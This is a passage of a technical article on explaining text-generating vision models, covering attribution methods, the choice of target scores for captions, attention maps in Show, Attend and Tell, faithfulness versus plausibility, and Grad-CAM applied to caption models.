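# Explaining models that generate text: image captioning, attention weights and the limits of classifier explanations

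## What changes when a model writes a sentence instead of choosing a label

Explainable AI is research into why a trained model produced a particular output. Researchers developed many of its best-known methods in the 2010s on image classifiers, neural networks that choose one label for a picture from a fixed list. These methods usually produce a heatmap, which is a copy of the picture coloured to show the parts that contributed most to the chosen label.

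Researchers have since applied these methods to models that generate text. Captioning models describe a photograph in a sentence, translation systems turn a sentence into another language, and multimodal language models take in both images and text and can write long answers. All of these models make a series of choices, whereas a classifier makes one. A ten-word caption takes at least ten choices, each of which depends on the image and any words already written. This makes it less obvious what a heatmap explains and harder to check whether the heatmap is right.

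### Explaining a single label

A classifier turns an image into one raw number per label, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. To explain the label "dog", a researcher takes the number for "dog", called the target score, and divides the credit for it among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its attribution. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods that do this after training into three families, according to whether they use gradients, pass the score backwards through the network, or remove parts of the input.

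The gradient family starts from calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score $S_c$ with respect to every pixel of an image $I_0$:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The size of $w$ at a pixel sets the brightness of the heatmap there, and one backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The map measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Letzgus and colleagues define contribution differently. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the contribution of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$, where $\tilde{x}$ is a reference input that scores zero. A pixel that equals its reference value therefore contributes nothing, even if the score is very sensitive to it. A later method, integrated gradients, extends this idea to non-linear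 networks by adding up the gradients along a path from the reference to the actual image.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, founded the second family. Their method starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer as "relevance", keeping the total constant:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

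In the simplest version each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they sent it. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to neuron $k$, it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and its three inputs contributed 4, 1 and −2, a total of 3. Dividing the relevance in proportion gives them shares of 8, 2 and −4, which add up to 6. The negative share marks an input that worked against the result. Keeping the total constant is not enough to determine the shares. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that keeps it constant but makes no sense, because it counts every input as favouring the prediction. The choice of rule therefore matters, including for captions.

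The third family of methods uses ablation, which means removing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier switched to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used many random masks instead of one moving square. Their heatmap is the sum of the masks, each weighted by the label's probability when that mask was applied. Masking needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on models whose internals are inaccessible. However, it is slow, and the effect of hiding one part can depend on which other parts are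 visible. Shapley values, from game theory, account for this by averaging over every possible combination of visible parts, but Letzgus and colleagues consider that infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 inputs.

All these procedures need a single number to work on. With a classifier, the choice of number is nearly automatic, but it can still affect the explanation. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit instead of the probability because a drop in the other labels' scores is enough to raise a label's probability.

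### How a caption model produces a sentence

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) described a captioning model with two parts. The encoder is an image network that compresses the photograph into one vector. The decoder is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and carries a running memory from each step to the next. The decoder receives the image vector once, at the start, and then a start token. (A token is a unit that a model reads or writes, such as a word, a piece of a word or, in newer models, a patch of an image turned into a vector.) The decoder then computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The model picks one word, which becomes the next input, and this repeats until the model emits a stop token.

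The probability of a whole caption $S$ for an image $I$ then follows from the chain rule of probability. It is the product of the probabilities of the words, each given the image and all the words before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Training raises this sum for captions that people wrote. When the model is used, it searches for a sentence with a high sum. Vinyals and colleagues did this by keeping the 20 best partial sentences at every step. Current multimodal models have a different architecture and usually take in a question alongside the picture, but the product is the same. *Tracing the Evidence*, a September 2026 paper on such models, starts from the same formula with the question added.

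Every step can be seen as a classification in which the vocabulary is the list of labels. Walker and Ewetz (2025) conclude in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method made for classifiers can explain any single generated token. To explain the word "dog", a researcher replaces the class score with $\log p(\text{dog} \mid I, \text{a})$ and runs the rest of the code unchanged.

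### What the old methods leave out

Each word in a caption after the first depends on both the image and the earlier words, so the image can affect it directly or through those words. A picture of a dog can make "barks" likely directly. It can also lead the model to write "dog", which then makes "barks" likely whatever the picture shows. A heatmap for "barks" that holds the earlier words fixed shows only the direct effect. Walker and Ewetz object to the common practice of computing such direct scores for each generated token and adding them up, because it leaves out all influence that passes through earlier output. When they included that influence in text-only language models, scores on their tests of explanation quality rose by up to 40% on average.

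An image also has no single correct caption. Four of the five datasets that Vinyals and colleagues used supply five human-written captions per image, and a good caption may match none of them. Two people rating the same machine caption typically agreed only 65% of the time. This affects attribution because "dog" competes for probability with acceptable words such as "puppy" and "animal" as well as wrong ones such as "cat". A region that shifts probability from "puppy" to "dog" shows up in the heatmap even though it changes the wording and not the content.

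A model can also write many words without evidence from the image. After "a dog on top", for example, it can predict "of" from the preceding words alone. The tendency to write a word because it usually follows the preceding ones, whatever the image shows, is called a language prior. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports that most tokens in a model's free-form answers depend little on the visual input, and its method selects the visually relevant tokens before drawing a heatmap.

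*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) measures how unevenly a model's dependence on the image is spread across the tokens it writes. The test compared the model's next-token predictions with and without the image, keeping the question and the earlier part of the answer fixed. On geometry problems, the most image-dependent 3.2% of reasoning tokens (33,180 out of about 1.05 million) accounted for 74.1% of the total difference. Written-out geometry contains long stretches of algebra, so the share of image-dependent tokens is surely higher in a ten-word caption, but the dependence is probably uneven there too.

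Some tokens even become more likely when the image is obscured. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) scores each token between −1 and 1 by comparing its probability under the real image and under a heavily noised copy. It calls these tokens "image-negative" if they score below −0.25. An attribution method will still draw a heatmap for such a word, and the colours may not show that the word owes little to the image.

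### Choosing the target score

A caption offers many numbers to explain, and the explanation can depend heavily on which one a researcher chooses, as an invented example shows. A photograph shows a dog leaping for a frisbee, and a model has written "a dog catches a frisbee". A researcher masks the dog's head, then its body, then the frisbee. After each masking, the researcher feeds the model the same five words and records the probability it gives each one in its place. This method, called teacher forcing, is needed because a model left to write freely might produce a different sentence, with no "catches" to score. The table omits the stop token, and its last row gives the probability of "cat" at the point where the model wrote "dog".

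| Word, given those before it | Nothing masked | Head masked | Body masked | Frisbee masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| dog | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| catches | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| frisbee | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| cat (instead of "dog") | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With nothing masked, the caption has probability 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.10, and its natural logarithm is −2.29. The attribution of a region is the amount by which the target score falls when that region disappears:

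| Target score | Head | Body | Frisbee |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-probability of "dog" | 0.69 | **0.92** | 0.22 |
| log-probability of the whole caption | 1.39 | 0.92 | **2.30** |
| "dog" rather than "cat" | **2.08** | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The model, photograph and masks stay the same, but the highest-scoring region depends on the target score. For the word "dog", it is the body, the largest visible part of the animal. For the whole caption, it is the frisbee, because hiding it makes "catches" and "frisbee" less likely as well as "dog". For "dog" rather than "cat", it is the head. The body scores zero on this target because hiding it makes both words less likely by the same factor of 2.5.

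The figures for the whole caption are the sums of the word-by-word figures, as the chain rule requires. The two uses of "a" add nothing here, but in a long answer, small, meaningless fluctuations on hundreds of such words can add up to a large amount. The table also reflects a language prior. With the frisbee hidden, "frisbee" keeps half its probability because "a dog catches a" already suggests it.

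The third target is a contrastive one. It subtracts the score of a rival word, the foil, from the score of the word the model wrote. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so that sum cancels and the difference in log-probability equals the difference in logits:

$$\log p(\text{dog}) - \log p(\text{cat}) = z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}$$

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) developed this approach for text-only language models, with versions based on gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and erasure. They argue that choosing a word also determines its part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of these. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary attribution often gives most credit to "from", which explains the "-ing". The credit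 moves to "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and to "stop" when it is compared with "walking". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the same target, the difference between the two words' logits, and measures how much each input token adds to it.

A contrastive explanation requires someone to choose a foil, the alternative that the output is compared with. Asking why the label is "dog" rather than "cat" produces a different heatmap from asking why it is "dog" rather than "wolf". When a model writes a thirty-word answer, there is no obvious alternative sentence to use as the foil.

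Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, a gradient-based method for image networks, used the log-probability of the whole caption as the score to explain. They also showed that the heatmap closely follows the answer being explained. When the question was what colour a fire hydrant is, the map for "red" covered its red lower part, the map for "yellow" its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" all of it. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) warns that gradient methods can give distorted maps when the model chooses a token mainly because of a language prior.

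Some commercial models return text and no probabilities, which rules out all three targets in the table. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) handles this case with "scalarizers", functions that turn an output text into a number. One option is to alter the input, generate a new text, and measure how similar it is to the original output. If a second language model measures the similarity, the explanation also depends on how that model scores it.

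### Boxes, regions and numbers

Object detectors raise the same problem as captions. A detector returns boxes with labels, and the boxes shift when part of the image is masked, so no box may exactly match the one being explained. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a similarity score as the target. For each masked image, it compares the original box with every box the detector proposes. It multiplies the overlap of the two boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities and by the detector's confidence that the new box holds any object, then keeps the highest product. The maps often extended outside the box, because objects nearby can help detection, as ski poles did for skis. In segmentation, the network labels every pixel. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation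 Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) sums the logits of one class over a set of pixels chosen by the user, which can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. In its example for "sky" over a whole street scene, the heatmap was strongest on a tree.

Explaining a model's prediction of a quantity requires a reference value. Letzgus and colleagues use an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 and the item sells for 1,100. If the price is measured from zero, each bidder gets credit for roughly half of it. But if the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, it is more useful to explain why the price was 1,100 rather than 1,000, and the bidder who offered 1,100 gets all the credit. The reference value is the alternative used for comparison, as "cat" was in the caption.

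### Attention weights

Many models that write also contain numbers that look like a ready-made explanation. Attention is a mechanism by which a network, at each step, mixes together information from many positions, such as image patches or earlier words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, around it. The current position supplies a query vector $q$. Every position $j$ that it can draw on supplies a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The network scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

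$$\alpha_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The attention weights $\alpha_j$ are never negative and sum to one. They can be laid over the image patches as a heatmap with no extra computation. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit.

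Each patch adds its value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, to the output, so the patch with the largest weight may not contribute the most. Suppose three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first patch has the value vector (0.1, 0) and the second has (2, 1), the first adds about (0.07, 0) to the output and the second adds about (0.49, 0.24). A heatmap of the weights would still show the first patch as by far the most important.

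Attention weights also differ from all three families of attribution because they have no target score. The network computes them before it chooses the next word, and the same mixture feeds the logits of both "dog" and "cat". An attention map from that step therefore cannot show why the model preferred one to the other. There is also usually more than one map. The original transformer's decoder had six layers, each with eight attention mechanisms that read from the input, so every output word came with 48 sets of weights over the source sentence.

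### Faithful and plausible explanations

People who call a heatmap good may mean that it is faithful or that it is plausible, two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a model predict that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

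The detector that found skis by their poles shows that a heatmap can look wrong to a viewer and still be faithful to the model. A viewer who expects the heatmap to cover the named object would rate it poorly, although it may accurately show that the model relies on context. In the invented caption, hiding the frisbee made "dog" less likely, so a map for "dog" that left the frisbee blank would look tidier but be less faithful.

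Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They reject comparison with human annotations for a similar reason, since these record what a model ought to use. By that standard, some of the evidence for contrastive explanations is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Yin and Neubig tested whether their attributions picked out the words that determine another word's grammatical form, as "teenagers" does for "themselves". Contrastive attributions did better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. But a language model may predict "themselves" on some other basis, and an explanation that correctly identified that basis would score lower on this test.

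*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts an experiment that shows how misleading it can be to judge heatmaps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps from properly trained classifiers with heatmaps from networks that had random weights or had learned from random labels. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed. The others produced maps that looked much the same either way, including a neat outline of a handwritten zero from a network that could not recognise digits. Later work complicated the verdict, because for some tasks a network's architecture alone can produce object-shaped maps. Chaszczewicz takes this as a reason not to treat any explanation method as reliable regardless of the task.

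Tests that don't involve people usually rely on ablation, which means removing what the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues used masking as their reference. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and masking maps was 0.254, against 0.168 for an older gradient method. The higher correlation is still weak, and this was for classifiers, where everyone agrees on the target score. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere and call for degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

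## Show, Attend and Tell: attention maps offered as explanations of captions

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) added attention to the encoder-decoder design of *Show and Tell*. They published the attention weights as pictures, one per word, and presented them as a way to interpret the captions. The model predates the transformer by two years and is easier to inspect, because each word has a single set of weights, which cover only the image.

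### From an image grid to the next word

*Show and Tell* compressed the photograph into one vector. Xu and colleagues instead took their vectors from an earlier layer of the image network, which still has a separate vector for each part of the picture. That layer is a 14 × 14 grid, so the decoder receives 196 vectors $a_1, \dots, a_{196}$ of 512 numbers each. The decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose running memory consists of a hidden state $h$ and a memory cell. It produces word $t$ as follows:

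1. A small network scores every location, using that location's vector and the hidden state from the previous step: $e_{ti} = f_{\text{att}}(a_i, h_{t-1})$.
2. A softmax turns the 196 scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ti}$.
3. The weights combine the grid vectors into a single context vector, $\hat{z}_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$.
4. The LSTM computes its new state $h_t$ from the context vector, the previous word $y_{t-1}$ and the old state $h_{t-1}$.
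5. The model computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

$$p(y_t) \propto \exp\big(L_o(E y_{t-1} + L_h h_t + L_z \hat{z}_t)\big)$$

Here $E$ turns the previous word into a vector, and $L_o$, $L_h$ and $L_z$ are learned matrices. The grid vectors $a_i$ serve as value vectors.

The state $h_{t-1}$ determines the attention weights for word $t$, but it has not yet received word $t-1$ as input. In "a dog catches a frisbee", the weights for "catches" come from a state that has received "a" but not "dog", although the model has just used that state to predict "dog".

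### Soft and hard attention

The averaging in step 3 is called soft attention, and each weight is a location's share of the average. Xu and colleagues also built a version with hard attention, which picks one location at random, using the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that location's vector. Ordinary gradient training works for soft attention because it is smooth, but random picking is not, so they trained the hard version with a form of reinforcement learning that favours picks that make the human caption more probable. The two versions produced captions of similar quality on COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. Hard attention scored 25.0 and soft attention 24.3 on BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words a caption shares with human captions. Soft attention did better on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human captions, with 23.9 against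 23.0.

Two additions to the soft version affect how its maps look. One is a penalty during training:

$$\lambda \sum_i \Big(1 - \sum_t \alpha_{ti}\Big)^2$$

Show, Attend and Tell adds a training penalty that pushes the weights at each location to add up to about one over the whole caption. A ten-word caption has a total weight of only ten to share among 196 locations, so the model cannot reach that target. The penalty is smallest when every location receives the same total, about 0.05, so it discourages the model from focusing on one object for the whole caption. Xu and colleagues found that it raised BLEU scores and made the captions richer. But because training rewarded covering the picture, some of the weight on a patch of background may be there regardless of the word being generated.

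The other addition is a gate, a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 that the model computes from $h_{t-1}$ and multiplies with the context vector. When $\beta_t$ is near zero, the model uses almost nothing from the context vector at that step. The published maps plot the attention weights $\alpha$, not $\beta$. These weights always sum to one, so a word still gets a full map even when $\beta_t$ is near zero.

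### What the published maps showed

Xu and colleagues drew each map by enlarging the 14 × 14 grid of attention weights by a factor of 16 and blurring it. For captions such as "A woman is throwing a frisbee in a park", they showed maps in which the weight fell on the object named by a word. They concluded that the learned alignments agree very strongly with human intuition. They supported this with selected examples and did not measure how often the maps agreed with human intuition.

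"Show, Attend and Tell" also includes maps for mistaken captions, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand" and "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", and suggests that they give an intuition about why the model went wrong. If the weight for "clock" lies on an object in the woman's hand, a viewer may reasonably guess that the model misidentified that object, but the map supports only the part about location. In the appendix, the hard-attention model captions the same image "A woman is holding a donut in his hand". Attention weights are not calculated with respect to a particular word's score, so the map cannot show why a model would prefer "clock" to "donut".

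Later work suggests that models make many errors even when their attention weights fall on sensible regions. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, found that their captioning model attended to reasonable regions even when the caption was wrong, and that it failed at counting or at recognising textures and fine-grained categories. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, measured this in four multimodal language models that answered questions about text in photographs. The models attended to the region containing the answer about as strongly when they were wrong as when they were right. Supplying a crop of that region as an extra input raised one model's accuracy on small text from 39% to 70%. The models had trouble making out the detail, which an attention map cannot show because it records only locations.

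### What a map leaves out

The map for a word shows only how the model mixed that step's context vector, but information from the image can also reach the word in other ways. Before the first word, two small networks compute the LSTM's starting state from the average of all 196 grid vectors, so the decoder has information from every part of the image before any attention weights are computed. The LSTM's memory also retains information from earlier context vectors. If the frisbee received weight while the model was writing "dog", that information can help produce "frisbee" three words later, when the weights may be on another part of the image. Each grid vector also summarises an area much larger than its own cell, and these areas overlap heavily.

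The attention map does not show how the text generated so far influences the next word. The previous word enters the formula for the next word directly, as $E y_{t-1}$, and all the earlier words contribute through $h_t$. They also influence the attention weights, which the model computes from its hidden state.

Ma, Kalantidis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision*, point out that because an LSTM can store what it has taken from the image and use it later, training doesn't force the model to put weight on an object when it names it. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Prophet Attention*, give an example in which a later captioning system described a woman holding a "yellow" umbrella that was actually red. The system gave the most weight to the woman when it wrote "yellow" and to the umbrella when it wrote "wearing", two words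 later. The weights fitted the words already written better than the word to come. Liu, Ren and colleagues attribute the wrong colour to the misplaced attention, although a single example cannot establish that.

In *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018) give some idea of how much the text matters. They fed four kinds of captioning model their own captions and computed the gradient of each word's probability with respect to the image vector and the previous word. The probability was about ten times more sensitive to the previous word than to the image. Sensitivity to the image peaked at nouns, and it was lower for the noun at the end of a nine-word caption than for the one near the start. These models had no attention, so the ratio may not carry over to Xu and colleagues' model. The ratio also depends on the numerical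 scale of the two inputs, and sensitivity is not the same as contribution. The decline in sensitivity to the image is easier to interpret, since the words already written narrow down the next one as a caption grows.

Lu and colleagues tried to show this balance. Their model can put weight on a "visual sentinel", a vector drawn from the decoder's own memory, instead of on the image. They call the share of weight left for the image the word's visual grounding probability. It was above 0.9 for words such as "red" and "woman" and low for "of". It was also relatively low for "phone", which usually follows "cell". One of Xu and colleagues' mistaken captions describes a man talking on his "cell phone", and they display the attention map for "phone". A viewer would naturally search the bright area for something that resembles a phone, but the preceding word "cell" may have been enough to produce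 "phone". However, the grounding probability is itself an attention weight, so it needs the same kind of checking as the map.

### Measuring the maps against human boxes

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, used a measurement instead of selected examples. They used Flickr30k Entities, a set of captioned photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the things each noun phrase refers to. The attention correctness of a word is the share of its attention weight that falls inside the box. If the cells inside the box have weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, the score is 0.54. A phrase such as "a group of people" gets the score of its best word, so that words like "of" do not lower it. Using the best word favours learned attention over uniform attention, which gives every word in the phrase the same score, but Liu and colleagues report that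 averaging over the words did not change their main conclusion.

Uniform attention spreads its weight evenly over the picture, so its score is the fraction of the image that the box covers. The other two rows of the table compare Xu and colleagues' soft attention with a version that Liu and colleagues also trained on human boxes. All scores come from 1,000 test images.

| Attention | Reference captions | Generated captions |
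|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.321 | 0.400 |
| Learned from captions alone | 0.384 | 0.520 |
| Also trained on human boxes | 0.433 | 0.579 |

For the first column, Liu and colleagues fed the model human captions (teacher forcing) and recorded the attention weights at each word. Each phrase therefore had a box if annotators had drawn one for it. On average, 38% of the learned attention fell inside the box, only six percentage points more than if attention had been spread evenly over the image.

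The second column covers captions that the models wrote themselves, which may contain phrases that no annotator boxed. Liu and colleagues scored a phrase only if it matched, word for word, a phrase in one of the human captions for the same image. That left 909 phrases for the ordinary model and 901 for the box-trained one, compared with 14,566 in the first setting before exclusions. (The uniform score of 0.400 is for the 909 phrases; for the 901 it is 0.397.) The matched phrases had larger boxes, which accounts for part of the higher scores, though the lead over uniform attention also doubled to 12 points. The model and a person also agreed on these phrases. A clock that the model invented would rarely match a human caption, so these figures are little evidence about the maps for mistaken captions, where Xu and colleagues hoped that maps would help.

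The scores depended heavily on box size. For the smallest third of the boxes in generated captions, uniform attention scored 0.12, learned attention 0.25 and box-trained attention 0.37. For the largest third, the scores were 0.74, 0.81 and 0.83. When the object was small, about three-quarters of the learned attention lay outside the box, even for phrases the model got right.

### Training attention on human boxes

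To train on boxes, Liu and colleagues turned each box into a target map $b_t$, with equal weight inside the box and none outside. They added a second term to the training loss, $-\sum_i b_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}$, which is small when the model's weights lie inside the box. Words without a box, such as "is", add nothing to this term. For COCO, which outlines objects but doesn't link the outlines to caption phrases, they matched nouns to object categories by similarity of meaning, so "boy" was matched to the outline of a person.

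Captions improved slightly, with BLEU-4 rising from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO, and METEOR rising by 0.1 and 0.3. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer model. Box training raised its grounding score from 4.1 to 8.4 out of 100, while BLEU-4 rose from 26.0 to 26.8. The grounding score counts an object word only if the model both wrote it correctly and attended to the right region. Attention can evidently change a lot without much effect on the words.

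Liu and colleagues also report that images with high attention correctness had better captions, with a BLEU-4 of 28.1 in the top third and 25.4 in the bottom third. Large objects may explain some of this, since they raise attention correctness automatically and are probably easier to describe. He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019), in *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, found no such link when they used eye movements as the human standard. They compared the gaze of people describing photographs with the maps of a soft-attention model. The correlation between a map's similarity to human gaze and caption quality was 0.01 for where people looked and −0.05 for the order in which they looked. A program that only predicts which parts of a picture catch the eye matched human gaze better than the captioning model did.

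Pedersoli, Lucas and colleagues (2016) raised attention correctness without training on boxes. Their model, described in *Areas of Attention for Image Captioning*, scores pairs of words and regions directly and adapts its regions to each image. Trained on Flickr30k, it reached 0.402 on reference captions and 0.611 on generated ones. The second figure is higher than that of Liu and colleagues' box-trained model, but the two models wrote different captions and so had different phrases scored.

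### Agreement with people and faithfulness

A high attention correctness makes a map plausible, because the bright area is where a person expects it. It is also some evidence of grounding, since the model took most of that step's context vector from the object it named. But it is not evidence of faithfulness, because the score depends only on the weights and the box, not on the probability of the word. If the gate $\beta_t$ were zero, the context vector would contribute nothing to the word, but attention correctness would stay the same. A model that wrote "phone" only because the previous word was "cell" could score a perfect 1. A faithful map can also score badly if the model relies on context, as the ski detector did.

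Training on boxes makes the problem clearer, because it raises the score by rewarding the model for matching the boxes people drew. The box-trained model may rely more on the named objects, or it may only have learned to put its weights there. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. The ordinary and box-trained models come close to this case because they produce similar captions but different maps. However, the captions are not identical, and the models' reasoning may differ too. Researchers later debated much the same issue in text classifiers.

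Testing faithfulness requires changing the weights, or what they multiply, and measuring the effect on the output. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that accuracy in multimodal language models fell clearly when the experimenters scaled down the attention weights on the image regions relevant to the answer, so the weights do affect those models' output.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, compared the weights with the value vectors they multiply. They used pairs of medical scans of the same patient, one taken with a contrast agent and one without. Models often answered a question correctly from the contrast scan and wrongly from the plain one, even though their attention maps for the two were very similar. The researchers then transferred either the weights or the value vectors from the contrast scan to the plain one. On liver scans, transferring the weights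 raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3-VL by 22 percentage points, and transferring the value vectors raised it by 38. They had selected questions that the model got wrong on the plain scan, so accuracy could only go up, and part of both gains may come simply from disturbing the model. The probability of the correct answer also rose more with the value vectors (5.5 points) than with the weights (1.4 points).

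## Grad-CAM and region tests on caption models without attention

Many captioning models have no attention weights to visualize. One is neuraltalk2, a public program with much the same design as *Show and Tell*, so its LSTM receives the photograph only once, as a single vector. Two methods from 2016 papers can explain captions from such models. Grad-CAM uses gradients, and caption-guided saliency reruns the model with only one region of the image.

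### The Grad-CAM computation

A convolutional network consists of layers of channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and its responses at every position form a grid called a feature map. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where channels respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects and the grid still records where those patterns are. In VGG-16, the image network inside neuraltalk2, the grid is 14 × 14. Selvaraju and colleagues compute a heatmap for a target score $y$ as follows:

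1. Run the model and record the activation $A^k_{ij}$ of each channel $k$ at each grid position $(i,j)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $y$ with respect to every activation.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ positions, which gives one weight per channel:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the feature maps in these proportions and set negative results to zero:

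$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose there are two channels and four grid positions. The first channel has activations of 4, 1, 0 and 0 and a weight of 0.5. The second has activations of 0, 1, 3 and 0 and a weight of −0.4. The weighted sums are 2.0, 0.1, −1.2 and 0. Negative sums are set to zero, so the heatmap shows 2.0, 0.1, 0 and 0. The third position counted against the target and the fourth had no effect, but they look the same on the map.

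The averaging in step 3 gives a channel the same weight everywhere in the picture, so the gradients determine only how much each channel counts, and its activations determine where it brightens the map. If a channel responds to two dogs and only one of them affects the caption, the map highlights both.

Selvaraju and colleagues justify removing the negative values by showing that it helps the maps locate objects. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, keeping the negative values raised the error in locating the labelled object from 59.65% to 74.98%. This result gives reason to expect tidier maps, but not maps that are more faithful to the model. The negative values also contain information. Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradients to map the regions whose removal would make the model more confident of the target.

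Grad-CAM's computation is exact for a classifier that averages each feature map and feeds the averages straight into a linear layer. Before step 4 removes the negative values, the values in the Grad-CAM map add up to the classifier's score, apart from any constant term. In neuraltalk2, further layers and an LSTM lie between the feature maps and the words, so the weights are only a linear approximation of what those parts do.

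### One map for a whole caption

For neuraltalk2, the target score was the log-probability of the whole caption, and the other steps stayed the same. In one example, the map covered every kite and person in the picture, although they were small. In another, it covered a pizza and a man but not a woman nearby, whom the caption did not mention. The kite example doesn't show that every kite mattered, because a channel that responds to kites brightens all of them.

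Selvaraju and colleagues also tested captions from DenseCap, a model that draws boxes in a picture and describes the contents of each. They took its captions for three boxes in one photograph and used Grad-CAM to make a map from neuraltalk2 for each caption. The maps matched the boxes, although neuraltalk2 had never trained on boxes. This is better evidence than the other examples, because the photograph stayed the same and only the text changed. A method that marked whatever was most eye-catching would have produced the same map three times. However, all the evidence on captions is qualitative, since they showed examples and did not measure how often the maps were right.

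A map for a whole caption also gives little information about single words. One of the published captions is "A bathroom with a toilet and a sink". If both fixtures are bright, the map does not show which fixture made which word likely. The model may have written "sink" mainly because it had detected a toilet, and the map could look the same.

Each channel's weight, like the caption's log-probability, is a sum over the words. A region that makes one word more likely and another less likely can therefore come out blank. The words do not count equally either. For a word $w$ with logit $z_w$, the gradient of its log-probability is

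$$\nabla \log p(w) = \big(1 - p(w)\big)\Big(\nabla z_w - \overline{\nabla z}\Big)$$

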